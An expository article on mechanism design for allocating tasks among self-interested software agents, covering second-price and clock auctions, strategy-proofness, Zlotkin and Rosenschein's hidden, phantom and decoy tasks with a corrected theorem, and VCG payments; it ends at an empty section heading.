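# Task allocation protocols in which AI agents gain nothing by misreporting

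## Reports, payments and what it means to gain nothing by lying

A task allocation protocol is a set of rules for deciding which agent does each piece of work, or which agent gets to use a shared resource such as computing time. A company that owns all the agents can look up what each one can do and tell it what to do. Allocation is harder when the agents have different owners, as with the scheduling programs of two rival delivery firms. Each agent then has information that the protocol needs and nobody else can check, such as what a job would really cost it, and it may serve its owner better by misreporting it.

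Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to choose rules so that self-interested participants with private information still reach a good result. Researchers in artificial intelligence began applying it to software in the 1990s. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, imagined representatives of several companies meeting to agree on a protocol for their machines. The representatives cannot dictate how another company's agent behaves, but they can choose rules under which no company would profit from building an agent that cheats.

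### One task, three agents

Suppose a buyer wants one task done and three agents could do it. The work would cost agent A 30, agent B 50 and agent C 70, and each agent knows only its own cost. The buyer wants the agent with the lowest cost to do the work, but can only learn the costs by asking the agents.

If the buyer asks for costs and then orders the cheapest agent to work for nothing, all three will report enormous costs. So the buyer has to pay, and the natural rule is to give the task to the lowest bidder and pay it what it bid. Under that rule, an honest A receives 30 for work that costs it 30 and gains nothing. If it bid 49, it would still win and would gain 19. A should therefore overstate its cost, but the best amount depends on B's bid, which A doesn't know. If A guesses too high and bids 55 while B bids 52, the task goes to B, which spends 50 on work A could have done for 30.

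In 1961, the economist William Vickrey proposed a different payment rule for sealed-bid auctions. In the version for a buyer of services, which Nisan describes in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, the lowest bidder still gets the task, but the buyer pays it the second-lowest bid. Here is what A earns under each rule when B and C bid 50 and 70.

| A's bid | A's profit if paid its own bid | A's profit if paid the second-lowest bid |
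|---|---|---|
| 20 | −10 | 20 |
| 30 (its true cost) | 0 | 20 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 49 | 19 | 20 |
| 55 (B wins) | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column never rises above 20, and the same holds for any agent against any rival bids. Suppose an agent has cost c and the lowest bid among the others is p.

- If c is below p, an honest bid wins and earns p − c. Underbidding wins too, at the same price p. Overbidding changes nothing while the bid stays below p, and above p it loses a profitable job.
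- If c is above p, an honest bid loses and earns zero. Overbidding loses as well. Underbidding makes no difference until the bid drops below p, at which point the agent wins and receives p for work that costs it more.

The rule works because an agent's bid decides only whether it gets the task, and another agent's bid sets the price. For example, B could take the task from an honest A by bidding 25, but it would then receive 30 for work that costs it 50. If an agent's cost c equals the price p, it earns zero whether it wins or loses.

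### The terms

An agent's *type* is the private information it has that matters to the allocation. In the example the type is a single number, the cost, but it can also be a list of tasks or a chance of success. The agent's *report* is what it tells the protocol about its type, whether true or false. The *mechanism* is the rule that turns all the reports into an allocation and, where there is money, payments.

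A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is at least as good for an agent as any other, whatever the other agents do. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if, for every agent, reporting its true type is a dominant strategy. Let u(r, R) be the payment an agent receives minus its actual cost when it reports r and the others report R. If the agent's true type is t, strategy-proofness requires u(t, R) ≥ u(r, R) for every r and every R.

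An allocation is *efficient* if it minimises the agents' total cost, which here means that A does the work. (Without money, the word means only that no agent can be helped without hurting another.) A mechanism is *individually rational* if it leaves no honest agent worse off than if it had stayed out. The second-lowest-bid rule meets both conditions, since the cheapest agent wins, the winner never receives less than its cost, and the losers neither pay nor work. This rule is the simplest case of the VCG payment, which extends the idea to many tasks at once.

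Because the inequality is weak, strategy-proofness guarantees that an agent can't gain by lying, but a lie may leave its payoff unchanged. B loses nothing by bidding 31 instead of 50, yet that bid cuts A's payment from 50 to 31, so B could hurt a competitor without hurting itself. The definition also covers only lies by a single agent. If A and B agree beforehand to split the proceeds, B can bid 69 and raise A's payment to 69.

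The argument also assumes that each agent's cost depends only on what that agent itself knows. Suppose instead that the task is equally hard for everyone and the three numbers are only estimates of how hard it is. The agent that underestimated most is then likely to win, and an agent that simply reports its estimate will tend to regret winning. Nisan calls this the winner's curse and warns that most of the basic results stop holding once one agent's information is relevant to another's value.

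### Honesty that is best only on average, or only among the honest

Many protocols make honesty the best strategy only on average, which is a weaker guarantee than making it a dominant strategy. Suppose two agents compete for a task, and each believes that the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer gives the task to the agent with the lower report and pays it an amount halfway between that report and 100. An agent with cost 30 that reports 30 wins 70 per cent of the time and makes 35 when it wins, so its expected profit is 24.5. Reporting 40 brings a larger payment less often, and reporting 20 brings a smaller payment more often. Either one lowers the expected profit to 24. Honesty is best here only if the other agent is honest and the belief about its cost is right. An agent that learned its rival's cost was 90 would report 89 and collect 94.50 instead of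 65. Economists call honest reporting in this case a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium. It leaves agents with a reason to spy on one another, which they would not have under a strategy-proof mechanism.

The weaker promise doesn't save the buyer money in this case. With these two agents, the average payment is about 66.7 under both the halfway rule and the second-lowest-bid rule. This is an instance of a general theorem called revenue equivalence. Under fairly mild conditions, two mechanisms that allocate in the same way must pay the same on average, up to a constant for each agent. The theorem assumes that the agents don't mind risk, and Nisan points out that it fails when they do.

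The *ex-post Nash equilibrium* lies in between. Honesty is best whatever the others' types are, provided that they follow their own prescribed strategies. This can be weaker than dominance, as when A, B and C bid aloud, one after another, and the winner is paid the second-lowest bid. If B and C will bid their true costs, A should open with its own cost of 30. But suppose B is programmed to bid 1 after any opening bid below 40, and 80 otherwise. A then loses by opening honestly, but by opening with 45 it wins the task and is paid C's bid of 70. Honesty fails here only because B can react to A's bid in a way that no honest B would. When everyone submits a single sealed report and costs are private, every possible report is the honest report of some type, and Nisan shows that the two standards then coincide.

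### Why it is enough to study honest reports

Real protocols can involve offers, counter-offers and deadlines as well as reports. By the *revelation principle*, whatever a protocol achieves when all agents play dominant strategies, a strategy-proof mechanism in which agents simply report their types achieves too. Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, credits the result in this form to Allan Gibbard, who published it in 1973.

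Suppose each agent in a protocol has a dominant strategy, which specifies what it should do for each type it might have. We can build a new mechanism that collects the agents' reported types, works out what those strategies would do, and plays the old protocol on the agents' behalf. If an agent with cost 30 reports 45, the new mechanism plays the old protocol as an agent with cost 45 would. The agent could have played that way in the old protocol, but it would have gained nothing, because its strategy for cost 30 is dominant. It therefore gains nothing by lying to the new mechanism either.

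The same construction works for Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, and the halfway rule above comes from it. When the buyer pays the winner its own bid and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each of the two agents bids halfway between its cost and 100 in equilibrium. The halfway rule adds this markup for the agents. (Nisan solves the reverse case, a sale in which each of two buyers bids half of what the item is worth to it.)

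The principle greatly simplifies theoretical work. To prove that no protocol can reach some goal in dominant strategies, one need only prove that no strategy-proof protocol that asks agents for their types can. The principle is weaker as engineering advice. Nisan notes that a protocol with several rounds may save its participants a lot of communication and computation, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein warn that keeping things simple for the agents may require a complicated mechanism.

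### The same auction as a falling price

The buyer can also run the one-task auction without asking for numbers. It announces a price of 100 and lowers it in small steps. At each step, an agent either stays in or leaves for good. C leaves when the price drops below 70, and B leaves when it drops below 50. A is then alone and gets the task at about 50. The winner and the payment are the same as with sealed bids and the second-lowest-bid rule, and honesty is a dominant strategy in both formats.

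The falling-price version makes it much easier to see why A gains nothing by lying. If the price is at 60, leaving earns A zero for certain, while staying with the intention of leaving at 30 earns zero at worst. A can work this out without knowing anything about B or C. If the price ever reached 29, staying could bring only a loss or nothing, so A should leave. In the sealed-bid version, A chooses between an honest bid of 30 and an inflated bid of 35. The honest bid might lose and earn zero, while the inflated one might win at 50 and earn 20. To see that inflating is pointless, A has to go through the possible rival bids one by one and notice that whenever 35 wins, 30 would have won at the same price.

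*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) turns this difference into a definition. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, at any point where honest play and another strategy first diverge, the worst possible result of honest play is at least as good as the best possible result of the other strategy. Every such mechanism is strategy-proof, but some strategy-proof mechanisms, such as the sealed-bid auction, are not obviously strategy-proof. Li also proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when an agent can recognise it as dominant without reasoning case by case about what others might do. This simplicity seems to help people. In a laboratory comparison described in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024), the price matched the theoretical prediction in 76 per cent of open auctions and at most 20 per cent of sealed ones.

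With sealed bids, a dishonest buyer who sees A's bid of 30 can invent a rival bid of 31 and pay A almost nothing above its cost. If A suspects this, it has a reason to inflate its bid. In the falling-price auction, the buyer could also underpay A by pretending that B is still in and pushing the price down, but A still does best by staying in while the price is above 30. An honest buyer in this auction learns only that A's cost is no more than about 50, not that it is 30. Milgrom and Segal prove in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* that a broad class of falling-price auctions protects winners' privacy in this way and is obviously strategy-proof.

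The US Federal Communications Commission used a falling-price auction in its 2017 spectrum sale to buy broadcast rights from television stations. Software had to work out which stations could stay on the air without interfering with one another, a problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million possible conflicts. Most bidders had no way to check the software, but they didn't need to, because a station could see from the offers it might receive that it should stay in the auction until the price fell below what its rights were worth to it.

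The technical term "obvious" can mislead, however. Li observes that when White can force a win from a chess position, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, yet strong players still miss it. An agent with an obviously dominant strategy doesn't need to reason about other players' hidden moves, but it still has to be able to plan its own.

### Who is doing the reporting

So far "agent" has meant both the party that bears the cost and the party that sends the report. With software these are separate parties. The *principal* is the person or firm with an interest in the outcome, and the *proxy* is the program that reports on its behalf. The principal describes its type to the proxy, which turns that description into a report to the protocol. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, calls this arrangement a delegation stack and likens it to the revelation principle put into practice,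 because the proxy takes in a type and plays the strategy, as the imaginary mechanism did in the proof.

A false report can enter at either step. A firm whose cost is 30 may tell its proxy 45, and the proxy may pass that on. Or the firm may say 30, and the proxy, tuned to seek higher payments, may send 45. The protocol receives 45 in both cases. Strategy-proofness guarantees that reporting 45 earns the firm no more profit than reporting 30. But the proxy may not be built to pursue the firm's profit, so strategy-proofness doesn't guarantee that the firm does best by telling it the true cost.

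Theorists nonetheless hoped that game theory would fit software better than it fits people. The theory assumes that a player chooses a complete strategy in advance, covering every situation that might arise, and sticks to it. This is a strained description of people, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein pointed out that it is almost literally true of a computer program, because the designer writes the strategy before the program meets any other agent. A designer who knows that the protocol is strategy-proof can program the agent to report its true cost, without modelling competitors. Varian likewise suggested that game theory's "hyper-rational" player, often criticised as a model of people, might describe software agents rather well.

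Varian also saw a danger peculiar to programs that bargain for their owners, which is that such a program must contain the owner's lowest acceptable price and a naive one reveals it. If the program accepts any offer above that price, a buyer can start at zero and raise the offer in small steps until it accepts. Under a strategy-proof protocol, the owner has much less need to keep the price secret, at least while whoever runs the protocol follows the published rule.

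Even then, game theory was an imperfect match for programs, which, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein conceded, lack the unlimited reasoning power it often assumes. Language-model agents fit the theory imperfectly for another reason. Their behaviour comes from training and a prompt, and no designer has specified what they will report at each cost, so whether they play a dominant strategy when they have one has to be measured.

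## Swapping tasks without payment: hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

The second-lowest-bid rule needs a buyer with money. Agents that already have their own tasks can also save effort by swapping them, without payment. If two couriers each have a letter for the same street, one of them can deliver both. To find such savings, each courier has to tell the other which letters it has, and neither can look into the other's bag to check.

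Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this setting a *task-oriented domain*. It consists of the possible tasks, the agents, and a cost function c, where c(X) is the cost for a single agent to carry out all the tasks in the set X. The empty set has zero cost, and adding tasks to a set never lowers its cost. Agent 1 starts with the set T1 and agent 2 with the set T2. Each can finish its own set alone, at a cost that doesn't depend on the other agent, so neither loses anything if they fail to agree.

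An agent's type here is its set of tasks. The same cost function applies to both agents, and both know it. In the auction, everyone knew the task, but the costs were private.

The model covers quite different kinds of work:

- In the *postmen domain*, couriers start at a post office, deliver letters to addresses on a map and return. Carrying letters is free, so the cost of a set of letters is the length of the shortest round trip.
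- In the *database domain*, agents query a common database. One may want all female employees earning over $50,000 and another all female employees with more than three children. Both need the list of female employees, and one of them can fetch it for both. The cost is the number of database operations.
- In the *fax domain*, an agent pays to connect to each destination and can then send any number of faxes there.

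### How costs combine

Whether lying pays depends largely on how the costs of different tasks combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three classes of cost function.

| Class | Condition | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y) | Doing two sets together never costs more than doing them separately | Postmen on any map |
| Concave | c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X) whenever Y contains X | Extra tasks never add more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it | Database queries; postmen on a map without loops |
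| Modular | c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y) | Only the overlap between two sets saves anything | Faxes; postmen whose roads meet only at the post office |

Every modular function is concave, and every concave function is subadditive. Small changes in the rules can change which of these classes a domain belongs to. If couriers don't have to return to the post office, delivering two letters to addresses one unit away from it in opposite directions takes 1 unit of travel for each letter separately but 3 for both together, so the domain isn't even subadditive.

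The postmen domain is not concave in general. In one counterexample, the post office and six addresses, b to g, lie in that order on a ring road, with one unit between neighbours. A short cut of two units joins the post office to d, with another address, h, at its midpoint. A courier with letters for d, e, f and g travels 6 units by taking the short cut one way and the ring the other. This route already passes h, so a letter for h adds no distance. A courier with letters for all six ring addresses travels 7 units round the ring, and a letter for h adds a detour of 2 units. The same letter adds more distance to the larger set of deliveries, which concavity rules out.

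### Deals and how to reach one

A *pure deal* divides all the tasks in T1 and T2 between the agents. In a *mixed deal*, the agents divide the tasks into two bundles and draw lots, with agreed odds, to decide who does which bundle. An *all-or-nothing deal* is a mixed deal in which one bundle contains every task and the other is empty.

An agent's saving is the cost of its own tasks minus the expected cost of what it does under the deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that the protocol picks the deal with the largest product of the two savings, among those that leave neither agent worse off. It breaks ties by choosing the largest total saving, then at random. John Nash proved that, under certain assumptions, maximising this product is the only way of settling a bargain that meets a set of fairness conditions. The rule favours even splits, so it prefers savings of 2 and 4, whose product is 8,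 to savings of 0 and 6, whose product is 0.

With lotteries, the rule splits the gain exactly in half. In a subadditive domain, the agents can't do all the tasks for less than c(T1 ∪ T2), and they achieve that cost if one of them does everything. So the most they can save between them is

S = c(T1) + c(T2) − c(T1 ∪ T2).

If one agent saves s and the other saves S − s, the product s(S − s) is largest when s = S/2. An all-or-nothing deal gives each agent this amount if agent 1 does everything with probability

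p = 1/2 + (c(T1) − c(T2)) / (2c(T1 ∪ T2)).

The agent with more work of its own is therefore more likely to get the whole job. On average, each agent does as well from this lottery as from any other that maximises the product, so a protocol can ban all other deals without wasting effort.

The agents can also reach such a deal by haggling. In the *monotonic concession protocol*, both agents propose a deal at the same time in each round, and neither may ask for more than it did before. They agree once either agent offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If neither concedes in a round, the talks end and each does its own tasks.

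Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, combined this protocol with a strategy from the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Each agent calculates what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal as a fraction of what it would lose if the talks failed. The agent with the smaller fraction concedes, since it has relatively more to lose from failure. Suppose agent 1 asks for a saving of 8 and is offered 4, while agent 2 asks for 6 and is offered 1. The fractions are 1/2 and 5/6, so agent 1 concedes. If both agents follow this strategy, they reach the deal with the largest product. The strategy is an equilibrium if agents can propose lotteries. With only pure deals it isn't quite one, because when the fractions are equal in the last round, an agent can gain by not conceding while the other does.

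Both agents need to know T1 and T2 to work out which deals are worth proposing. The protocol therefore starts with both agents declaring their tasks simultaneously, and an agent can lie at this stage.

### Hiding a letter and inventing one

An agent can hide a task it has or invent one it doesn't have. An invented task is a *phantom* if the agent can't produce it when the other agent asks for it, and a *decoy* if it can. For example, if a courier claims to have a letter that doesn't exist, the letter is a decoy if the courier can write it on the spot. How easy decoys are to make depends on the domain.

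Suppose two roads leave the post office. Address b is one unit along one road, and address a is two units along the other. Both couriers have letters for both addresses, so each would travel 6 units alone, including the return. Under pure deals, honest couriers agree that one will go to b, saving 4 units, and the other to a, saving 2. They flip a coin to decide who goes where, so each expects to save 3.

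Now courier 1 hides its letter for b. Its reported trip costs only 4, so going to a would appear to save it nothing. The protocol therefore sends it to b, where it also delivers the hidden letter. Courier 1 saves 4 for certain, and courier 2 saves 2.

A phantom letter works equally well on this map. Courier 1 declares its real letters and claims to have another for address c, three units beyond b. Courier 2 won't go to c, because that round trip is 8 units and delivering its own letters takes only 6. So courier 1 has to take the letter for c, and the deal gives it the letters for b too, since b is on the way. It walks to b, turns back and saves 4 units instead of 3. Courier 2 can't check whether courier 1 delivered a letter of its own.

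With all-or-nothing deals, neither lie helps the liar. A courier that hides its letter for b does all the work with probability 1/3. Otherwise, courier 2 does all the declared work, and the liar still has to walk to b with its hidden letter. Its expected saving is 2.67, less than the 3 it would save by being honest. With the phantom letter, courier 1 appears to have twice as much work as courier 2, so it does all the work with probability 3/4 and saves only 1.5. In the remaining quarter of cases, courier 2 asks for the letter to c and discovers that it doesn't exist.

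General mixed deals offer less protection against hiding. When the letter for b is hidden, the all-or-nothing deal ties on reported savings with the deal that sends courier 1 to b. If the protocol picks one of them at random, the liar expects to save 3.33. A designer who wants to discourage hiding on this map must allow only all-or-nothing deals.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein had found a similar pattern in 1989, on a ring of eight units. Hiding a letter raised the liar's saving from 4 to 6 under pure deals, but cut it to 3.75 when the agents could propose lotteries.

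### A decoy that beats the lottery

A decoy can work in cases where these lies fail. On the ring road with the short cut, courier 1 has letters for d, e, f and g, at a cost of 6, and courier 2 has letters for b and c, at a cost of 4. Delivering all the letters together costs 7, so the pair can save 3, or 1.5 each. Courier 1 delivers all the letters with probability 1/2 + (6 − 4)/14 = 9/14, so its expected cost is 9/14 × 7 = 4.5, which is 1.5 less than 6.

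Courier 1 now claims an extra letter for h. Its own trip already passes h, so its reported cost stays at 6. The reported joint cost rises from 7 to 9, because a courier going round the whole ring must detour to h. The probability becomes 1/2 + (6 − 4)/18 = 11/18.

| | Honest report | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cost of courier 1's letters | 6 | 6 |
| Cost of courier 2's letters | 4 | 4 |
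| Reported cost of all letters | 7 | 9 |
| Reported saving for each courier | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that courier 1 does everything | 9/14 | 11/18 |
| Courier 1's real saving | 1.5 | 1.72 |
| Courier 2's real saving | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The lie leaves courier 1 worse off only in the reported figures. When courier 1 draws the whole job, it knows the letter for h is fake and walks 7 units, not 9. Its real expected distance is therefore 11/18 × 7 = 4.28 units, which saves it 1.72. When courier 2 draws the job, courier 1 writes a letter for h and hands it over, and courier 2 walks the full 9 units. The lie cuts the pair's total saving from 3 units to 2.22 because courier 2 sometimes makes a pointless detour.

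The gain arises because, in the formula for p, a larger joint cost moves the odds towards one half, which helps whichever agent had more than half the chance of doing everything. Courier 1 can exploit this without knowing where courier 2's letters are going, as long as it knows that its own letters cost more to deliver. It can then add decoys along its existing route, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that such a lie may help and never hurts. The same lie would hurt the agent with less work, because it would raise that agent's chance of doing everything.

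### Which lies pay

Zlotkin and Rosenschein asked the same question for every combination of cost function, deal type and lie. In their table below, "can pay" means that the lie benefits an agent in at least one situation of that kind, and "never" means that it benefits an agent in none. Four theorems and four examples are enough to fill all 27 cells, because some results imply others. For example, a lie that can benefit an agent in modular domains can also do so in concave ones, since every modular domain is concave.

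| Cost function | Deals allowed | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Subadditive | Mixed | Can pay | Only the penalty deters it | Can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | Never (corrected below) | Only the penalty deters it | Can pay |
| Concave | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Concave | Mixed | Can pay | Never | Never |
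| Concave | All-or-nothing | Never (corrected below) | Never | Never |
| Modular | Pure | Can pay | Never | Never |
| Modular | Mixed | Can pay | Never | Never |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | Never (corrected below) | Never | Never |

In two cells, a phantom task fails only because the other agent may discover it and the protocol punishes discovered lies. Suppose courier 1 had claimed the letter for h without being able to write one. With probability 7/18, courier 2 would draw the job and ask for the letter. The lie gains courier 1 about 0.22 units of travel on average, so if the rest of the deal stands, any penalty worth more than 4/7 of a unit makes the lie unprofitable. The 1989 paper assumed an infinite penalty. A protocol without money has to punish lies in some other way, such as extra deliveries or exclusion from future deals.

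### Why inventing tasks fails in concave domains

The proof for decoys is short. Suppose agent 1 adds a set L of false tasks to its report. By concavity, L adds no more to the joint cost than to agent 1's own cost:

c(T1 ∪ T2 ∪ L) − c(T1 ∪ T2) ≤ c(T1 ∪ L) − c(T1).

The reported gain S therefore can't fall. Agent 2 receives half of it, and this is a real saving, because agent 2 reported its own tasks truthfully and the figure already counts any decoys it may have to carry out. So agent 2 saves at least as much as it would if both agents reported truthfully. Carrying out the real tasks still takes at least c(T1 ∪ T2), so the two agents' real savings can't add up to more than they would under truthful reporting, and agent 1 therefore can't gain by misreporting.

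This argument doesn't apply to the ring road because the letter for h added 2 to the joint cost and nothing to courier 1's own cost, which can't happen in a concave domain. The argument uses only the equal split, so it works for mixed deals as well as all-or-nothing ones, and it covers phantom tasks too.

### Why hiding can still pay

Zlotkin and Rosenschein also claim, wrongly, that hiding a task never benefits an agent under all-or-nothing deals in any subadditive domain. Together with the result on decoys, this would mean that no lie is beneficial in concave domains under such deals, as they had announced in *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation* (1993). An example with three faxes disproves the claim about hidden tasks.

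Suppose connecting to Paris costs 2, London 2 and Tokyo 6. Agent 1 must send faxes to all three cities, which costs 10. Agent 2 must send faxes to Paris and London, which costs 4. The joint cost is 10, so if both agents report honestly, each saves 2 on average, and agent 1 does everything with probability 0.8.

Agent 1 now hides its Paris fax and reports a cost of 8. The joint cost is still 10, because agent 2 also has a fax for Paris. The probability that agent 1 does everything drops to 0.7. When it does, it connects to Paris for agent 2's fax and sends the hidden one at no extra cost. Otherwise it sends only the hidden fax, at a cost of 2. Its expected cost is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, compared with 8 under honesty. The lie raises its saving from 2 to 2.4 and cuts agent 2's from 2 to 1. The fax domain is modular, so hiding a task can benefit an agent even in the best-behaved of the three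 classes.

In general, hiding a shared fax with connection cost w lowers agent 1's expected share of the declared work by w/2, but agent 1 must pay w whenever agent 2 draws the job. Agent 1 therefore gains from the lie if it is still more likely than not to do everything, which happens when its reported tasks cost more than agent 2's. In the earlier examples of hiding, the liar's reported tasks cost less than the other courier's, so all-or-nothing deals removed the gain from lying.

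The last step of the published proof is wrong because it multiplies an inequality by c(T2) − c(T1) without checking the sign. If agent 1's tasks cost more than agent 2's, this factor is negative and the inequality reverses. The theorem does hold whenever the tasks the lying agent still declares cost no more than the other agent's.

An agent in the fax domain doesn't need to know the other's list to exploit this. If it knows that its reported cost will stay above the other agent's, it can hide any one fax. It gains if the other agent has a fax for the same city. If the other agent has none, its expected saving doesn't change, as long as the two reports still overlap.

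### An equilibrium or a dominant strategy?

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a protocol incentive compatible if telling the truth is an equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than strategy-proofness. But their theorems cover "any encounter", meaning every possible pair of task sets, and for decoys this is enough to establish strategy-proofness.

If both agents declare their tasks simultaneously and a fixed rule then picks the deal, a declaration that is best against every honest opponent is best against any opponent, as with sealed bids. So in concave domains with lotteries, an agent does at least as well by leaving decoys out as by including them, whatever the other agent declares.

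The argument doesn't cover the case where agent 2 declares a phantom letter and agent 1 draws the whole job, because agent 1's real trip may then be shorter than the rule assumed. The protocol could prevent this by making both agents deposit, before the draw, everything they have declared. The argument also fails if the agents haggle over several rounds, just as it did when the agents in the auction bid aloud. Only the equilibrium that Zlotkin and Rosenschein claimed then remains.

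When agents can hide tasks, honesty is not even an equilibrium, because agent 1 gained by lying in the fax example although agent 2 was honest. The all-or-nothing protocol is therefore not strategy-proof, even in a modular domain.

### Three or more agents

*Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, by Yagodnick and Rosenschein, extends the model to any number of agents. The lottery picks one agent to do all the tasks, with odds that give each of the n agents an equal share of the total saving. The resulting table has the same 27 entries. The proof on hidden tasks repeats the faulty step, and the fax example refutes this version too, since two agents are a special case of n.

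The decoy on the ring road also works against two opponents. If one courier has letters for d and e, another for b and c, and a third for f and g, each saves 2.33 when all are honest. The first courier can raise its own saving to about 2.63 by claiming to have a letter for h as well. It can add such decoys without risk if its own letters cost more to deliver than the average of the others'.

When there are more than two agents, some may prefer to make a deal without the rest. Suppose couriers 1 and 2 have letters for the same two addresses, and each would travel 8 units to deliver them. Courier 3 has a letter down a separate road, a trip of 6. Together, the three can deliver everything by travelling 14 units instead of 22. All 8 units of saving come from the overlap between couriers 1 and 2, but an equal split gives courier 3 a third of them. Couriers 1 and 2 get 5.33 between them, but could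 have kept all 8 by leaving courier 3 out. The cost function in this example is modular, so even modularity doesn't ensure that every subgroup will prefer the full group's deal to its own.

The *Shapley value* divides the saving by giving each agent the amount it adds when it joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. In this example, couriers 1 and 2 each get a saving of 4 and courier 3 gets nothing. Yagodnick and Rosenschein show that in concave domains, no subgroup can do better by leaving a group that uses this rule.

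Outside concave domains, there may be no stable division of the savings. In one example, each of three couriers would spend 4 alone, any two can do their combined work for 5, and all three can do everything for 8. A pair can therefore save 3, and the whole group can save 4. To keep every pair from leaving, the protocol would have to give each pair at least 3, which requires total savings of at least 4.5.

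Calculating the Shapley value directly requires the cost for every possible subgroup of agents, and the number of subgroups doubles with each new agent. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability*, avoid this by drawing one random order and crediting each agent with what it adds in that order. On average, each agent receives its Shapley value. To prevent rigging, each agent sends the others an encrypted random order and reveals its key only after receiving everyone else's encrypted order. The agents then combine all the orders into one.

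The Shapley rule doesn't remove the incentive to lie. With two agents it is the same as the equal split, so an agent still gains by hiding a fax. Decoys can also help a liar in subadditive domains, although with three agents it is harder to choose one that works. With the three couriers on the ring road, the decoy for h cuts the liar's expected cost from 2.83 to 2.72. If the liar also claims a letter for f, its expected cost rises to 2.98, more than if it had told the truth. Yagodnick and Rosenschein derive an exact condition for when a decoy helps, but to apply it, the liar must know a good deal about the other agents' tasks and do a lot of calculation.

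### What the model takes for granted

The results depend on a cost function that is the same for every agent and known to all. If one courier has a faster van, or only it knows how long its trips take, it can misreport its costs as well as its tasks, and none of these theorems apply. Each agent must also be able to calculate the costs, but finding the shortest trip through many addresses is a hard problem.

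The agents must keep to their deals, too. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed in 1989 that a courier can verify whether the other has delivered the letters it took over, but that false declarations can come to light only during the negotiation. So a courier never notices the other delivering a hidden letter. Hiding becomes riskier if agents meet repeatedly and remember what they saw, but the 1989 analysis treats each negotiation as if it were the only one.

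Finally, all-or-nothing deals require agents to care only about their average cost. In the honest version of the ring-road example, courier 2 could deliver its own letters at a cost of 4, but it accepts a 5/14 chance of a trip of 7 in exchange for an average saving of 1.5. A courier with only enough fuel for 5 units couldn't accept that deal. Deals that split the letters may also finish sooner, since both couriers work at the same time. According to the 1989 paper, if both agents have to wait until every letter is delivered, the set of acceptable deals changes completely, and a courier might prefer to deliver some of the letters itself rather than wait at the post office while the other delivers them all.

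## Paying agents according to the cost they save others

The couriers all had the same cost function, and no money changed hands. When agents have different costs that only they know, a buyer who can pay them can use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which extends the second-lowest-bid rule to many tasks. It is named after Vickrey and two economists who generalised his idea in the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. It works in three steps.

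1. Each agent reports what each task, and each combination of tasks, would cost it.
2. The mechanism finds the allocation with the lowest total reported cost.
3. For each agent, the mechanism works out the lowest cost at which the other agents could have done everything without it. It subtracts what the others' tasks cost in the chosen allocation and pays the agent the difference.

Suppose a buyer wants two tasks done, and three agents have these costs.

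| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 7 |

Suppose also that doing both tasks costs an agent the sum of its two figures. The cheapest allocation gives task 1 to A and task 2 to B, for a total of 9. Without A, B would do both tasks for 11. B's work costs 5 in the chosen allocation, so A receives 11 − 5 = 6. Without B, A would do task 1 and C would do task 2, again for 11. A's work costs 4 in the chosen allocation, so B receives 11 − 4 = 7. C receives nothing because the allocation would be the same without it. Two separate auctions, each paying the winner the second-lowest bid, would produce the same payments, because doing one task doesn't change the cost of doing the other.

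Now suppose B can do both tasks together for 8, perhaps because the tasks use the same data. The cheapest allocation gives both to B. This saves the other agents the 11 it would cost them to do the work, so B is paid 11 and makes a profit of 3.

Separate auctions work badly in this case. If B bids its stand-alone cost of 6 for task 1, A wins it and the total cost is 9 instead of 8. B could win task 1 by bidding 3, which is what the task adds to its cost if it also does task 2. But if a rival then took task 2, B would receive 4 for work that costs it 6. Under VCG, B can report all three of its costs, and the mechanism uses them to decide which tasks B should do.

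### Why honesty is a dominant strategy

Take any agent, and let c(x) be its true cost in allocation x. Let R(x) be the total reported cost of the other agents in that allocation, and let M be the lowest reported cost at which the others could do everything without it. If the mechanism chooses x, the agent receives M − R(x), so its profit is

M − [R(x) + c(x)].

M depends only on the other agents' reports, so the agent's own report affects only which allocation the mechanism chooses. The agent does best when R(x) + c(x) is as small as possible, and the mechanism minimises this sum if the agent reports its true costs. No other report can lead to a better allocation for the agent, even if the other agents are lying.

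For example, B might report 10 for the pair to try to get a larger payment. The mechanism would then go back to splitting the tasks between A and B. B would receive 7 for work that costs it 5, so its profit would fall from 3 to 2.

An honest agent's profit equals the amount by which its presence lowers the total reported cost. This can't be negative, because the mechanism could always leave the agent idle. VCG is therefore individually rational as well as strategy-proof, and it is efficient when everyone is honest.

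The proof can fail if the software finds an allocation that is only close to the cheapest, not the true minimum. The other agents must also be able to do the work without the agent being paid. If only A could do task 1, M would be undefined, and the buyer would need to fix a maximum price in advance. Reporting can also be a burden, since an agent facing 20 tasks has more than a million combinations to price. Someone also has to supply the money, because no efficient, strategy-proof payment rule can balance the budget in general.

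### How much the buyer overpays

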